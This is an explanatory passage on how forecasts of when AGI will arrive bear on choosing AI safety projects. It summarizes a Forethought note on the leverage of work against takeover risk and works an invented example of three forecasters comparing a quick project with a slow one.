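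People who favour work aimed at early arrival can accept these figures and still argue that other things matter besides the chance of finishing in time. If AI comes soon, few people will have worked on its risks, so each person may make more difference. Today's companies and methods are also likely to be the ones that matter in that case, which makes useful work easier to choose. Work aimed at early arrival may still be useful if AI comes late, while a ten-year project won't help if AI comes in two years.

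Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares the "leverage", or expected impact, that a strategy would have if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Later automation would leave more time to understand the problem and gather people and money. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would make its resources two to six times as large.

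Preventing an AI takeover also matters more if the future would otherwise go well. In the note's two estimates, a future without takeover is worth 29% or 54% more if automation comes by 2035 than if it comes by 2027. On those figures, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is worth as much as reducing it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

The note concludes that people who can start work on takeover risk immediately probably have the most leverage if AI comes within a few years, while funders have more if it comes closer to ten years from now. For work on making the future better in other ways, leverage is probably greatest if AI comes in ten years or more. But these are rough guesses, and Forethought warns that if it had made the estimates on a different day, a different date could have come out best for the value of the future.

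A project's expected good combines its leverage with a forecast. It is the probability that AGI arrives in each period, multiplied by the good the project would do if AGI arrived then, summed over all periods. In an example with invented values, a quick project does 8 units of good if AGI arrives within three years and 1 unit if it arrives later. A slow project does nothing if AGI arrives within three years, 2 units if it arrives between years 3 and 10, and 3 units if it arrives after that. The probabilities come from the three lognormal forecasts.

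| Forecaster | Median | Within 3 years | Years 3 to 10 | After 10 years | Value of quick project | Value of slow project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 10 years | 0.8% | 49% | 50% | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Omar | 10 years | 21% | 29% | 50% | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Ruth | 5 years | 37% | 31% | 32% | 3.6 | 1.6 |

Omar should choose the same project as Ruth, whose median differs from his, and a different project from Lena, whose median he shares. Each of them can make the choice from the chances for the three periods, without using the median.

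The choice also depends on the estimate of leverage. The quick project is estimated to do 8 units of good in the first three years. Omar should switch to the slow project if that figure is below about 6, while Lena should switch to the quick one only if it is above about 185. A better estimate of what the quick project can achieve could therefore help Omar more than a small revision of his dates, but neither is likely to change Lena's choice.

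The table treats the probabilities as fixed, which is reasonable for an author or a single researcher, but a government may be able to change them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that decision-makers who know an event has a 20% chance still know little about whether a given action would change that chance, and it recommends forecasts conditional on policy. In the earlier example of a slowdown, a government deciding whether to impose one would need to know that the event has a 60% chance without it and a 10% chance with it, because the overall 45% already includes a guess about what the government will do.
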